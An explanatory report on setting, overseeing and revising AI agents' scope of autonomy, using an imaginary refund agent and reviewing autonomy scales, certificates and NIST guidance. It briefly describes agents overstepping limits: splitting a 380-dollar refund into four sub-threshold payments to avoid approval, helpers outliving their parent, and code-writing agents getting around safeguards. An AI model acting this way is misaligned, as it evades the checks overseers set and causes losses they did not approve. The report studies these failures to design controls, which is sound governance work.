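# How organisations set, monitor and revise what AI systems may do on their own

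## What does an organisation grant when it lets an AI system act on its own?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a database, a payment system or a code editor. Organisations use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and each must decide which actions its agent may take without a person's approval. The agent's scope of autonomy consists of those actions and the limits on their amount, data, duration and setting.

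Employers have long made such decisions about people. A shop assistant, for example, may accept a returned kettle but need a manager to accept a returned television. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this experience applies to AI agents. For instance, organisations can give each role only the permissions it needs and never let one agent both start and approve a payment. Other parts do not apply, because agents can act faster than a supervisor can follow, every running copy of an agent has the same flaws, and the threat of dismissal does not deter agents.

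### From advice to action

Developers build most current agents around a large language model, a program that has been trained on a great deal of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. On its own, the model changes nothing outside the conversation. According to Reid and colleagues, the surrounding software, which they call the harness, makes the model an agent. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, so that the system plans a step, takes it, observes what happened and repeats the process. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent.

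When an AI system only advises on refunds, a clerk who reads the advice before paying can catch its mistakes. Once the system pays refunds itself, a wrong answer becomes a wrong payment. The clerk no longer checks each decision before it takes effect, and may have a different role in the process or none.

A single product often lets an AI system both advise and act. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,000 tools that connect to models through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to other software. Stein sorted them into tools for perception (searching the web, reading a database), reasoning (planning, calculating) and action (modifying something outside the agent). A language model classified each tool separately, because one server, the package in which tools come, may contain both tools that only read and tools that act. The model may have misclassified borderline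 cases, but only a minority of servers had no action tools. An organisation that connects a server so that its agent can look things up has therefore probably also given the agent tools to change things, unless somebody switches those tools off.

### The refund agent

The running example is an imaginary online retailer with an agent that can read orders, write to customers and pay refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, finds the delivery date, compares it with the returns policy, asks for a photograph, pays the refund, checks that the payment went through and writes to the customer to confirm it.

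Looking up the order is perception, comparing dates is reasoning, and the two messages and the payment are actions. The retailer might recover a wrong refund, with some effort and ill will, but it cannot unsend a message. The lookup also carries a risk, because it gives a system that writes to strangers access to a customer's name, address and purchases.

Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and report that customer-facing agents are tightly restricted for now. These agents typically follow a handbook of standard procedures and decline to answer when they find no relevant source. The consultations were not a survey, and the pattern may not hold everywhere, but it suggests that a refund agent that can issue payments itself is among the more autonomous customer-facing agents in current use.

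### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability, permission and autonomy are distinct properties of an agent, though people often confuse them. Capability is what the system can do, whether or not anyone allows it. Permission is what the organisation allows it to do, through the access it provides and the rules it sets. Autonomy is the extent to which the system acts without a person's involvement.

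Suppose that the retailer starts cautiously: the agent proposes refunds and a clerk approves every one.

- The retailer replaces the model with one that interprets the returns policy more accurately. Capability has gone up. The agent may do exactly what it could do before, and the clerk still approves every refund.
- The retailer keeps the model and connects the voucher system, so that the agent can offer vouchers as well, each with the clerk's approval. Only permission has changed.
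- The retailer changes neither the model nor the tools, but stops asking the clerk about some of the refunds. Autonomy has gone up, and nothing else.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same separation with a different pair of cases. One agent has a calculator and no other tool, yet runs in the background all day with nobody watching. The other has many tools and keeps stopping to ask its user what to do. They describe the first as high in autonomy and low in "agency", their word for the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. Their conclusion is that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise merely because models improve. (They also sort agents into five levels of autonomy, one of several such scales.)

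This argument rests on definitions and examples, and on those terms it seems right. But Feng and colleagues allow the "user" in their definition to be another AI agent, so a system that cleared every step with a second system would count as low in autonomy even if no person had seen any of the steps. That is the wrong measure for a retailer that must answer to customers, so the definition given above refers to a person.

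How well a permission limits an agent also depends on how it is enforced. Instructing the agent not to issue vouchers is a much weaker barrier than denying it access to the voucher system. Reid and colleagues use the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach, and they warn that it can grow while the agent is running, for instance when the other party to an exchange supplies a link and the agent follows it. If the refund agent opens links that customers send, it can reach whatever they lead to, regardless of the retailer's written rules. The usual answer is to restrict access rather than rely on instructions, following the security rule of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires.

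### The dimensions of a scope

"The agent may handle refunds" is too loose to count as a scope. An organisation can limit the scope along at least seven dimensions. The entries for the refund agent below illustrate the kind of limit each allows, but the actual figures are a separate decision.

| Dimension | What the organisation settles | For the refund agent, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Which kinds of step the agent may take | Paying a refund, but never changing a price |
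| Tools and data | Which systems and records it can reach | The orders of the customer who is writing, and nobody else's |
| Money and volume | Caps on each action and on the total | One cap per refund and another per day |
| Duration | When the grant lapses | Extra freedom that ends with the holiday season |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the action, and for how long | A delay before the payment leaves |
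| Setting | Where the agent works and with whom it deals | Private customers in one country |
| Approval | Which actions need a yes, and whose | A clerk for unusual claims, a manager for the largest |

The dimensions interact, so a limit on one can be useless without a limit on another. An agent that may pay out at most 20 dollars at a time, but any number of times, can pay out 20,000 dollars in a thousand payments. An organisation might accept one agent that reads all customer orders only to compile statistics, and another that writes to customers but sees no personal data. An agent that could do both could send one customer's address to another.

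Setting is easy to overlook because it can change without any decision by the retailer. Reid and colleagues note that consumers' own agents have begun to use customer-facing services. A retailer that tested its agent on people may find the agent corresponding with software that can file claims far faster than people do. Setting also affects whether an action can be reversed. Once an action has passed from one organisation to another, the first can no longer undo it alone, and recovery moves only as fast as people or courts do.

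Some agents can start other agents to help them, which complicates limits on both how long agents run and what they may do. Reid and colleagues advise that a helper should generally receive only part of its parent's authority. They describe cases in which helpers keep running unnoticed after the parent has stopped. They also describe cases in which an agent commits its organisation to a deal because the software checked the agent's authority at the start of the job but not again when the agent made the commitment.

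Governments have begun to recommend limits along some of these lines. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), lists measures to take at the outset, including limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also lists checkpoints that require a person's approval.

### A person in the loop, or on it

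An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a person, or a separate check, permits the action. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an action before the agent carries it out. For example, a clerk might open a queue of proposed refunds and release them one by one. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can step in, but does not approve each action. A supervisor might watch a running list of refunds, for instance, and have a button that pauses the agent.

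Both terms describe how an action is handled better than they describe a whole system. The retailer could use one agent for all refunds, with a clerk in the loop for large ones and a supervisor on the loop for small ones. Calling that agent "human in the loop" without saying for which actions would tell a customer or an auditor very little.

Being on the loop helps only if the supervisor can intervene before the harm is done or undo it afterwards. So it suits a payment that goes out after a delay better than a letter that goes out at once. Being in the loop is safer only if the clerk actually checks each request. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who face a stream of requests and come to approve them by rote. Finding out how often this happens, and how much reviewers miss, requires measurement.

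### Who can change the scope

The model developer trains the model inside the agent. It can change what the agent is able to do, sometimes with a single update, and can forbid certain uses in its terms. But only the deploying organisation, here the retailer, can decide to widen the agent's scope, for example by giving it access to the retailer's payment system. Many organisations buy finished agents from a supplier, whose default settings may become the scope if nobody at the retailer revisits them. Singapore's official framework covers agents from outside suppliers as well as those an organisation builds itself, Computer Weekly reports.

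The user is whoever makes the request, in this case the customer with the broken lamp. Customers can narrow the agent's scope for their own conversation by asking for a person, if the retailer offers one. They should not be able to widen it, and if a customer persuades the agent to give an excessive refund, there is a fault in how the limit is enforced. Within a company, however, an employee can widen a coding agent's scope by telling it to stop asking before it edits files, as long as the employer allows this.

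The agent's actions may affect people who have never dealt with it. If the retailer also runs a marketplace, a refund could come out of the account of an outside seller, who can complain or sue but has no control over the agent. An auditor checks whether the agent and its supervisors keep to the scope and reports the findings, but only the retailer can change the scope. A regulator sets limits on what the retailer may allow, though it does not normally choose the cap on a refund. Where the law gives it the power, it can also order the retailer to narrow the scope or stop using the agent.

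### Why the scope does not stay fixed

A scope that was sensible in March may be wrong by September even if nobody has changed it. Developers replace models, and a new model can be better on average but fail on cases the old one handled. Reid and colleagues call the abilities of language-model agents "jagged", meaning strong in some fields and weaker in others compared with people. They add that reliability, meaning success over repeated trials, is often what matters, and that a single good result does not establish it. New tools change what the agent can reach, and guidance changes too. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) appeared on 22 January 2026. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, had published version 1.5 by 20 May and updated it again on 5 June.

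After some months the retailer also has a track record of the agent's actions and their results, and can compare the agent's refunds with those a clerk would have made. A good record is a reason to grant more freedom, but it can also lead to automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has worked well before. Computer Weekly reports that Singapore's regulator has warned about this. A clerk who has approved four hundred correct refunds may read the next one less closely. This can weaken the check on which the record depends, even as the record strengthens the case for widening the agent's scope. Customers and staff also come to depend on the service, which makes the scope harder to reduce later than it would have been at the start.

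### "Super intelligence" in US federal documents

American guidance on agents from late 2026 uses an unfamiliar term, "Super Intelligence" or SI, for artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal departments and agencies to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence" or AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the change covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts.

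The order defines SI using US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. This includes the refund agent, as well as a much simpler program that only recommends products. In the technology industry, "superintelligence", usually one word, means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Both senses are in current use. Senator Bernie Sanders was using the industry's sense when he called on Congress to ban superintelligence in the week of Giella's article.

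The old and new terms are also both in use. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body whose guidance many organisations follow, now titles its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, the date of the original page), but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In quotations from federal documents written after the order, "SI" means what "AI" meant before, and "agentic SI" means AI agents.

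## Do scales of autonomy levels help to decide how much freedom to give?

An autonomy level is a step on a scale that describes how a person and a system divide control. Researchers have drawn up such scales since the 1970s, and a company that uses AI agents can now choose among several designed for them. The scales help people state who does what while the agent works. They help much less in deciding how much freedom to give the agent, because most leave out what happens when it is wrong.

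### From undersea robots to cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known early scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, while reviewing how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and one level higher it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At the highest, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone.

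A single autonomy level for a whole task hides differences between its stages, since a computer may gather information alone and still leave the decision to a person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore rated four stages separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They judged a design mainly by its effect on the operator, including workload, complacency and loss of skill, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Jamieson and Skraaning later agreed with another researcher, Kaber, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, so designers should be wary of using them to make predictions.

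Carmakers use six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, from the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE, an association of engineers. At level 2 the driver still does part of the driving, and at level 3 the system does all of it while it is engaged. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. *Automated driving*, a summary of the original levels, describes them as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". A feature's being at level 3 therefore does not settle whether anyone should use it on a given road.

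### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues based their scale for AI agents on the user's role. They illustrate it with an agent that helps a user study the economic effects of generative AI, using the same model and tools at every level.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Helps when called on, for instance by summarising a report the user has opened | The plan and every action |
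| 2, collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | The user can edit the plan and the agent's work, and take over any task |
| 3, consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4, approver | Works alone until it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches a consequential action | The user says yes or no at those points, and can specify beforehand which actions need approval |
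| 5, observer | Does everything and works around obstacles | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

Levels 3 and 4 are the hardest to tell apart. A level 3 agent asks what the finished report should look like, whereas a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of level 5 outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions are tasks so complex that a user's involvement makes the result worse, and closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

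At Level 4, the agent has to recognise consequential actions itself if the user has not listed them in advance. Feng and colleagues leave open how it could do so reliably, a weakness that matters to any organisation relying on approval gates.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case.

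The certificate would be included in the agent's metadata, so that other developers and agents could read it. Developers could use it to choose tests, looking more closely at long-term planning in a level 5 agent and at the timing of questions in a level 3 agent. They could also use it to decide which agents to combine, since a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions.

A certificate would lapse if the agent or its setting changed, for example if the agent gained a tool that can alter a database. The developer would then have to apply again, though a minor change might be approved faster. Feng and colleagues do not describe how the issuing body could revoke a certificate after an agent had misbehaved.

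The lapse rule would cause its own trouble for the online retailer with the refund agent. The developer holds the certificate, but the retailer can invalidate it by connecting the voucher system, perhaps without the developer knowing. The certificate would also establish less than a buyer might assume. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that can earn money alone carries similar risks to one that first needs a single click of approval.

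### What an agent can do and what it may do

A certificate caps the level at which an agent can operate, but someone still has to decide which level to permit. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, describe its approach in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 for a model that recognises patterns to C5 for a system that could run an operation by itself. They then choose an Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, that is no higher than the capability rating.

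| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Carry out one bounded task when called | Do the work, with the agent as a tool | The person who called the agent corrects the error, which stays within that task |
| A2, "instructions on" | Recommend, but not act | Give instructions, decide and act | The person who decides remains accountable, though bad advice can make the decision worse |
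| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out a workflow if each action has approval, can be reversed or has another safeguard | Supervise | Failures are now actions, and supervision and reversal limit the harm |
| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, sometimes irreversibly | Set goals and limits, and handle exceptions | Failures come mainly from how people designed the goals and limits |
| A5, "mind off" | Make and carry out decisions under a policy | Write and authorise the policy | The organisation that delegated the authority answers for a failure of governance |

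If the risk is unacceptable at one level, the reviewers consider a lower one. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. They rule out operating any agent at a level for which the organisation is unwilling to be accountable.

They describe two systems that the company holds below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job (C4) but runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but may only advise (A2), since nobody can undo a wrong equipment decision once the equipment is down a well.

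The two cases show that a company can apply the distinction, but not that applying it prevents harm, because Zheng and colleagues report no outcomes. They also do not report how often two reviewers would choose the same level. They leave the refinement of the levels and the consistency of reviewers' judgements to future work.

A level number also means little without the name of its scale. An A2 agent at ExxonMobil cannot act at all, but Feng and colleagues assign level 2 to OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser on the user's behalf. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) borrows Feng's five roles but lets the observer intervene, whereas Feng's observer can only switch the agent off.

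### Measuring autonomy

Somebody must watch an agent run or read its code to check what level it has in practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure something other than autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest an "assisted evaluation" instead. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they run it again with a user who only approves or rejects, and then with one who also gives advice, until it reaches that rate. The least user involvement it needs to do so determines its level.

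Under this procedure, an agent's level again depends partly on its capability. An agent that never consults anyone and gets many refunds wrong would fail the first round, and could receive a lower level than a more accurate agent that works equally alone. Yet both would run equally unsupervised once the retailer had switched them on. The retailer must therefore find out separately how much help an agent will get, because the test measures only how much it needs.

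Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people actually gave the company's models. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median stretch of work between stops lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving any actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic acknowledges that duration is a rough measure, because a better model may finish the same work sooner.

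An agent's autonomy can be assessed by inspecting its code, without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. Three researchers rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how its agents interact, whether a person is in the loop, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Some of these attributes are easy to read from the code. For example, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never.

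Eight of the ten applications got the highest mark for actions, and seven got it for operating without human involvement. The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But for actions, which an organisation most needs to know about, agreement was only 0.30, because developers can add custom tools that raters may interpret differently. Inspecting code is therefore an easy way to find a missing approval setting, but it doesn't reliably show everything an agent can reach.

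### One agent at several levels

Suppose the refund agent writes up each claim with nobody involved, and a clerk then approves every payment. The agent is at observer level for writing up claims and at approver level for payments, so neither level, nor an average of the two, describes the whole agent.

The retailer can use the carmakers' solution and give a level to each type of action. Safin and Balta go further and let the level change at a single step, so a fixed checkpoint before payment lowers the agent to approver level only at that step. But the levels are not independent. If the clerk sees only the agent's write-up, a mistake in the unchecked draft can get through the payment check, so the clerk also needs the photograph and the order record.

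Splitting a payment is a harder case. Suppose refunds above 100 dollars need approval, a customer claims 380, and the agent pays 95 dollars four times. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, since a model that finds large payments blocked may simply try smaller ones. Each payment is within the agent's permission and its autonomy level has not changed, but it has paid out 380 dollars without a clerk's approval. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn more generally that steps that look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful.

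A finer scale would not solve this, because the problem is what the retailer counts as one action. The approval threshold, like any cap on single payments, must be paired with a limit on the total, in this case the total paid on an order. The payment system, not the agent, has to track that total. Measurement can miss the problem for the same reason. Anthropic could examine only single actions in the data from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, and could not reconstruct the sequences they formed.

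### Can one number carry consequence and reversibility?

Anthropic's data suggest that a level of autonomy is not enough to decide how much freedom an AI system should have. Anthropic had Claude score almost a million AI actions from 1 to 10, once for risk and once for autonomy. Sending automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A company that ranked these two uses by autonomy alone would put stricter controls on the reminders, the less risky of the two. The scores are a model's estimates, and Anthropic could not tell whether some actions were only simulations, but the contrast does not depend on exact values.

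Safin and Balta deal with this by adding a second scale, for what the agent can perceive and affect. Its four levels are a model with no tools, one that can only read outside sources, one that can make changes that are easy to undo, and one that can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They place reversibility on this scale because it is a property of the action. A clerk's approval may make a wrong refund less likely, but it does not make the money easier to recover.

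With two scales, some combinations look better than their autonomy level alone suggests. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings to an internal page is highly autonomous but cannot alter official records. Safin and Balta consider it viable even under strict rules. Their judgement is based on reasoning rather than data, and read access can be harmful too, as the refund agent's access to addresses shows.

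*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) starts from the action and derives the highest level at which an organisation may automate it. The answer depends on five properties:

- how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong;
- whether, and how quickly, someone could undo it;
- whether there is time for a competent person to review it;
- whether a check independent of the model can verify it;
- whether an adversary could influence the information behind it.

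Reversibility matters most, because a mistake that can be undone takes some effort to fix but need not do lasting harm. If a decision must be made faster than a person can review it, the organisation has to either allow the action without individual approval or not automate it.

This order works better for the retailer than starting from a level. The retailer can first work out how bad a wrong refund would be and whether it could get the money back, and then choose between an approver and an observer.

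Other frameworks treat the autonomy level as one factor among several. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats capability, autonomy and the consequences of errors in a given field as three separate axes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) combines Feng's levels with twelve other dimensions of risk, each scored from 1 to 3 and then averaged. Averaging can hide a serious problem. For example, eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 average about 1.17, which looks like low risk. The framework therefore also uses the highest single score when setting the final tier.

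### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top of the scale, and *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) takes the same position. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on their own scale, which measures how much a model controls how a program runs. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides whether to continue. At the top, it creates and runs new code. Their opening premise is that each step up transfers control from people to the system, which is true almost by definition on this scale.

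They next argue that risk grows as people give up control. They drew on research, product marketing and news reports to consider fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that autonomy increases the risks to privacy, safety and security, and brings both benefits and risks for efficiency and helpfulness. Because they did not count incidents, their survey shows that autonomy creates more ways for things to go wrong, but not how often things do. The agent that scans legislation is a counterexample to a strict version of the claim that giving up control increases risk, because removing supervision adds little risk when an agent can change almost nothing.

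Mitchell and colleagues draw the line at the last step because, below the top level, developers control the code an agent can use and can, for instance, block its contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might open routes that nobody foresaw, or get around a safeguard.

The paper defines "fully autonomous" in two ways, and much depends on which is used. The broader definition covers any model that creates and runs new code. This includes ordinary coding agents, many of which work inside a container (a walled-off part of a computer), so the proposal would forbid a large class of products already in everyday use. The narrower definition covers only systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". It is easier to defend, because the proposal would then only require people to keep limits that the agent cannot remove.

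Mitchell and colleagues also find no clear benefit from full autonomy that would offset the harms. They consider arguments that autonomous systems could help explain human intelligence, correct human errors or, as artificial general intelligence, help solve problems such as hunger. They respond that even such a system should remain under some human control. The exceptions that Feng and colleagues allow are a more practical challenge to this view, as are decisions made too fast for anyone to review. These are reasons to leave people out of individual decisions, but they do not show why people should lose the power to stop the agent.

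The remaining premise is that people in control will catch machines' errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They had independent information and strong reason to check, but a clerk with a queue of refunds may have neither.

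Two of the same authors have since made this objection in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. If so, the partly autonomous systems favoured in the 2025 paper are less safe than they appear. The 2026 paper calls on organisations to support reviewers rather than withdraw them, for example with breaks, rotation between tasks and practice in doing the work unaided.

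One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan. Anthropic's figures give the objection some support. Newer users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, which suggests that people who stop approving each action may still be watching. The figures do not show whether those interruptions caught the most important errors.

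## What does NIST's guidance ask for?

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US agency NIST, lists results that an organisation should be able to show, such as a working way to switch a system off. Several of these depend on the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear in pursuit of its aims. The framework has no scale of autonomy levels and does not specify how much freedom a given system should have.

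### Four functions and 72 outcomes

Congress called for such guidance in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released the framework in January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page in its online resource centre. The framework is voluntary, and NIST wrote it for every sector and use of AI. The framework's definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers the refund agent.

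The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies, duties and habits across the whole organisation. Map covers the context of a particular system, including its purpose, the people it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing the system and tracking its risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about those risks.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes an outcome. None of the subcategories mentions agents or autonomy by name. NIST says the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and an organisation may apply some or all of the outcomes. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then move to Map, after which they should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead with a system. They then move on to Measure and Manage, and return to earlier steps as the system or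 its setting changes. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests ways to reach each outcome.

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks, though not binding, often influence what regulators expect and what buyers demand of suppliers, especially in finance. A company that sells agents to banks may therefore be under pressure to follow the frameworks.

### The outcomes that bear on autonomy

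Twelve outcomes relate most directly to what an agent may do without approval. NIST does not prescribe a document for each, so the last column of the table gives examples of what the online retailer might produce.

| Outcome | What NIST asks for | What the retailer might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process, with clear roles and a set frequency | A review calendar with a named owner |
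| Govern 1.6 | A way to keep an inventory of AI systems | A register that lists the refund agent, its model, its tools and its owner |
| Govern 3.2 | Policies that define and distinguish people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them | A page stating who approves refunds, who watches the agent and who may pause it |
| Map 1.5 | Documented risk tolerances | A limit on monthly losses from wrong refunds, signed by an executive |
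| Map 2.2 | A record of the system's knowledge limits and of how people will use and oversee its output | A list for clerks of claims the agent judges badly, such as faults that no photograph can show |
| Map 3.3 | A specified application scope, based on the system's capability, context and category | A statement that the agent handles refunds for private customers in one country |
| Map 3.5 | Processes for human oversight that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented | The approval procedure, and results from a test of how many errors clerks catch |
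| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring of the system's functionality and behaviour in production | Logs of every refund, with a regular check on a sample |
| Measure 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation, and evidence that the remaining risk is within tolerance and the system can fail safely | Test results set against the loss limit, and a trial with the order database switched off |
| Manage 1.1 | A decision on whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed | A dated decision, with reasons |
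| Manage 2.4 | Mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use | A pause control, the names of those who may use it, and a record of drills |
| Manage 4.1 | A monitoring plan for after deployment, including appeal and override, incident response, recovery and change management | A plan for customers who contest a decision, and for what happens when the supplier replaces the model |

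Map 3.3 comes closest to a scope of autonomy, but an application scope defines what a system is for, not what it may do without approval. "Refunds for private customers" would satisfy the wording but leave open the cap on each payment, the daily total and whether a clerk is needed. Map 3.3 also refers to the system's capability, so if the retailer read it alone, it might let the agent do whatever the agent does well, even where nobody could undo a mistake. NIST covers the consequences of mistakes in Map 3.2 (the costs of errors in relation to risk tolerance) and Map 5.1 (the likelihood and size of each impact). The retailer has to read all three together to set a sensible limit.

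Measure 2.6 is the most demanding of the twelve because it requires comparing the agent's results with the tolerance in Map 1.5. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Suppose the retailer will accept losses of 1,000 dollars a month from wrong refunds. The agent pays 5,000 refunds a month, averaging 40 dollars, and 0.5% of them are wrong and unrecoverable. Those 25 refunds lose the retailer 1,000 dollars, which is exactly the limit. If the retailer then accepts larger claims and the average refund rises to 80 dollars, the expected loss doubles and the agent exceeds the limit, even though it is no less accurate.

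A single tolerance treats one wrong refund of 1,000 dollars the same as 25 wrong refunds of 40 dollars, so the retailer may want a separate limit on the largest single loss. It can also miss harms with no obvious dollar value, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation should document the risks it cannot or will not measure, so that it still considers them when making its decision.

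NIST asks for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly when it has to operate beyond the limits of its knowledge. For example, if the order database is down, the refund agent should pass the claim to a clerk instead of guessing the purchase date. Measure 2.3 adds that the organisation should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those of deployment, so testing the agent only on tidy, honest claims would not be enough.

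Two outcomes concern the people who oversee the agent. The retailer could meet Govern 3.2 by writing down that a clerk approves large refunds. To meet Map 3.5, it must also assess the oversight process. If clerks approve requests by rote, the written role is accurate but the check is of little use. NIST does not say how to test a reviewer or what share of errors a reviewer should catch.

Manage 2.4 does not define "supersede", "disengage" or "deactivate". On one reasonable reading, the retailer could supersede the agent by handing its work to clerks or another system, disengage it by cutting its connection to the payment system, or deactivate it by shutting it down. NIST sets no time limit for any of these responses. If the agent pays a refund every ten seconds and takes an hour to pause, it will make 360 more payments in that time. The trigger is performance "inconsistent with intended use",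 so a retailer that described the intended use vaguely under Map will struggle to say when to use any of these responses.

Measure 2.4 covers monitoring the system in production, on which NIST has since published a separate report. Manage 4.1 covers how the organisation responds to what it observes, including a way for customers to appeal and a procedure for changes. Manage 3.2 extends monitoring to third-party pre-trained models, which matters to a retailer whose supplier can replace the model inside the agent overnight.

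Govern 1.5 leaves the frequency of review to the organisation. It covers the risk management process and its outcomes, so a retailer could review its procedures every year without checking whether the agent's refund cap was still right. Manage 2.4 deals directly with taking a system out of use, but no outcome in the catalogue describes how an organisation should decide to give a system more freedom.

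### Who sets the risk tolerance

NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". An organisation should first follow any criteria that the law, its sector or its profession has set. If there are none, it should define a "reasonable" tolerance and then use the framework to manage risks against it. NIST expects tolerances to differ between organisations with different priorities and resources, and to change over time.

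A hospital and a lamp shop need different risk limits, so a single figure for every sector would make little sense. But when each organisation sets its own limit, the one that saves money by using an agent also decides how much risk the agent may pose to others. A retailer can easily limit its own losses from overpaid refunds. Its customers are harmed when the agent wrongly refuses a claim or reveals an address, yet they have no say in the limit. NIST partly addresses this problem by asking for feedback from affected communities, a way for users to appeal, and a record of the risks that remain for them. These measures take customers into account, but the organisation still makes the decision.

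NIST also notes that a system that replaces human work needs some human baseline to compare it with, and that such baselines are hard to establish because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people. The retailer is better placed than most to set one, since it may know how often clerks pay refunds they should have refused. It is less likely to know how often they refuse valid claims, because some of those customers will have given up without complaining.

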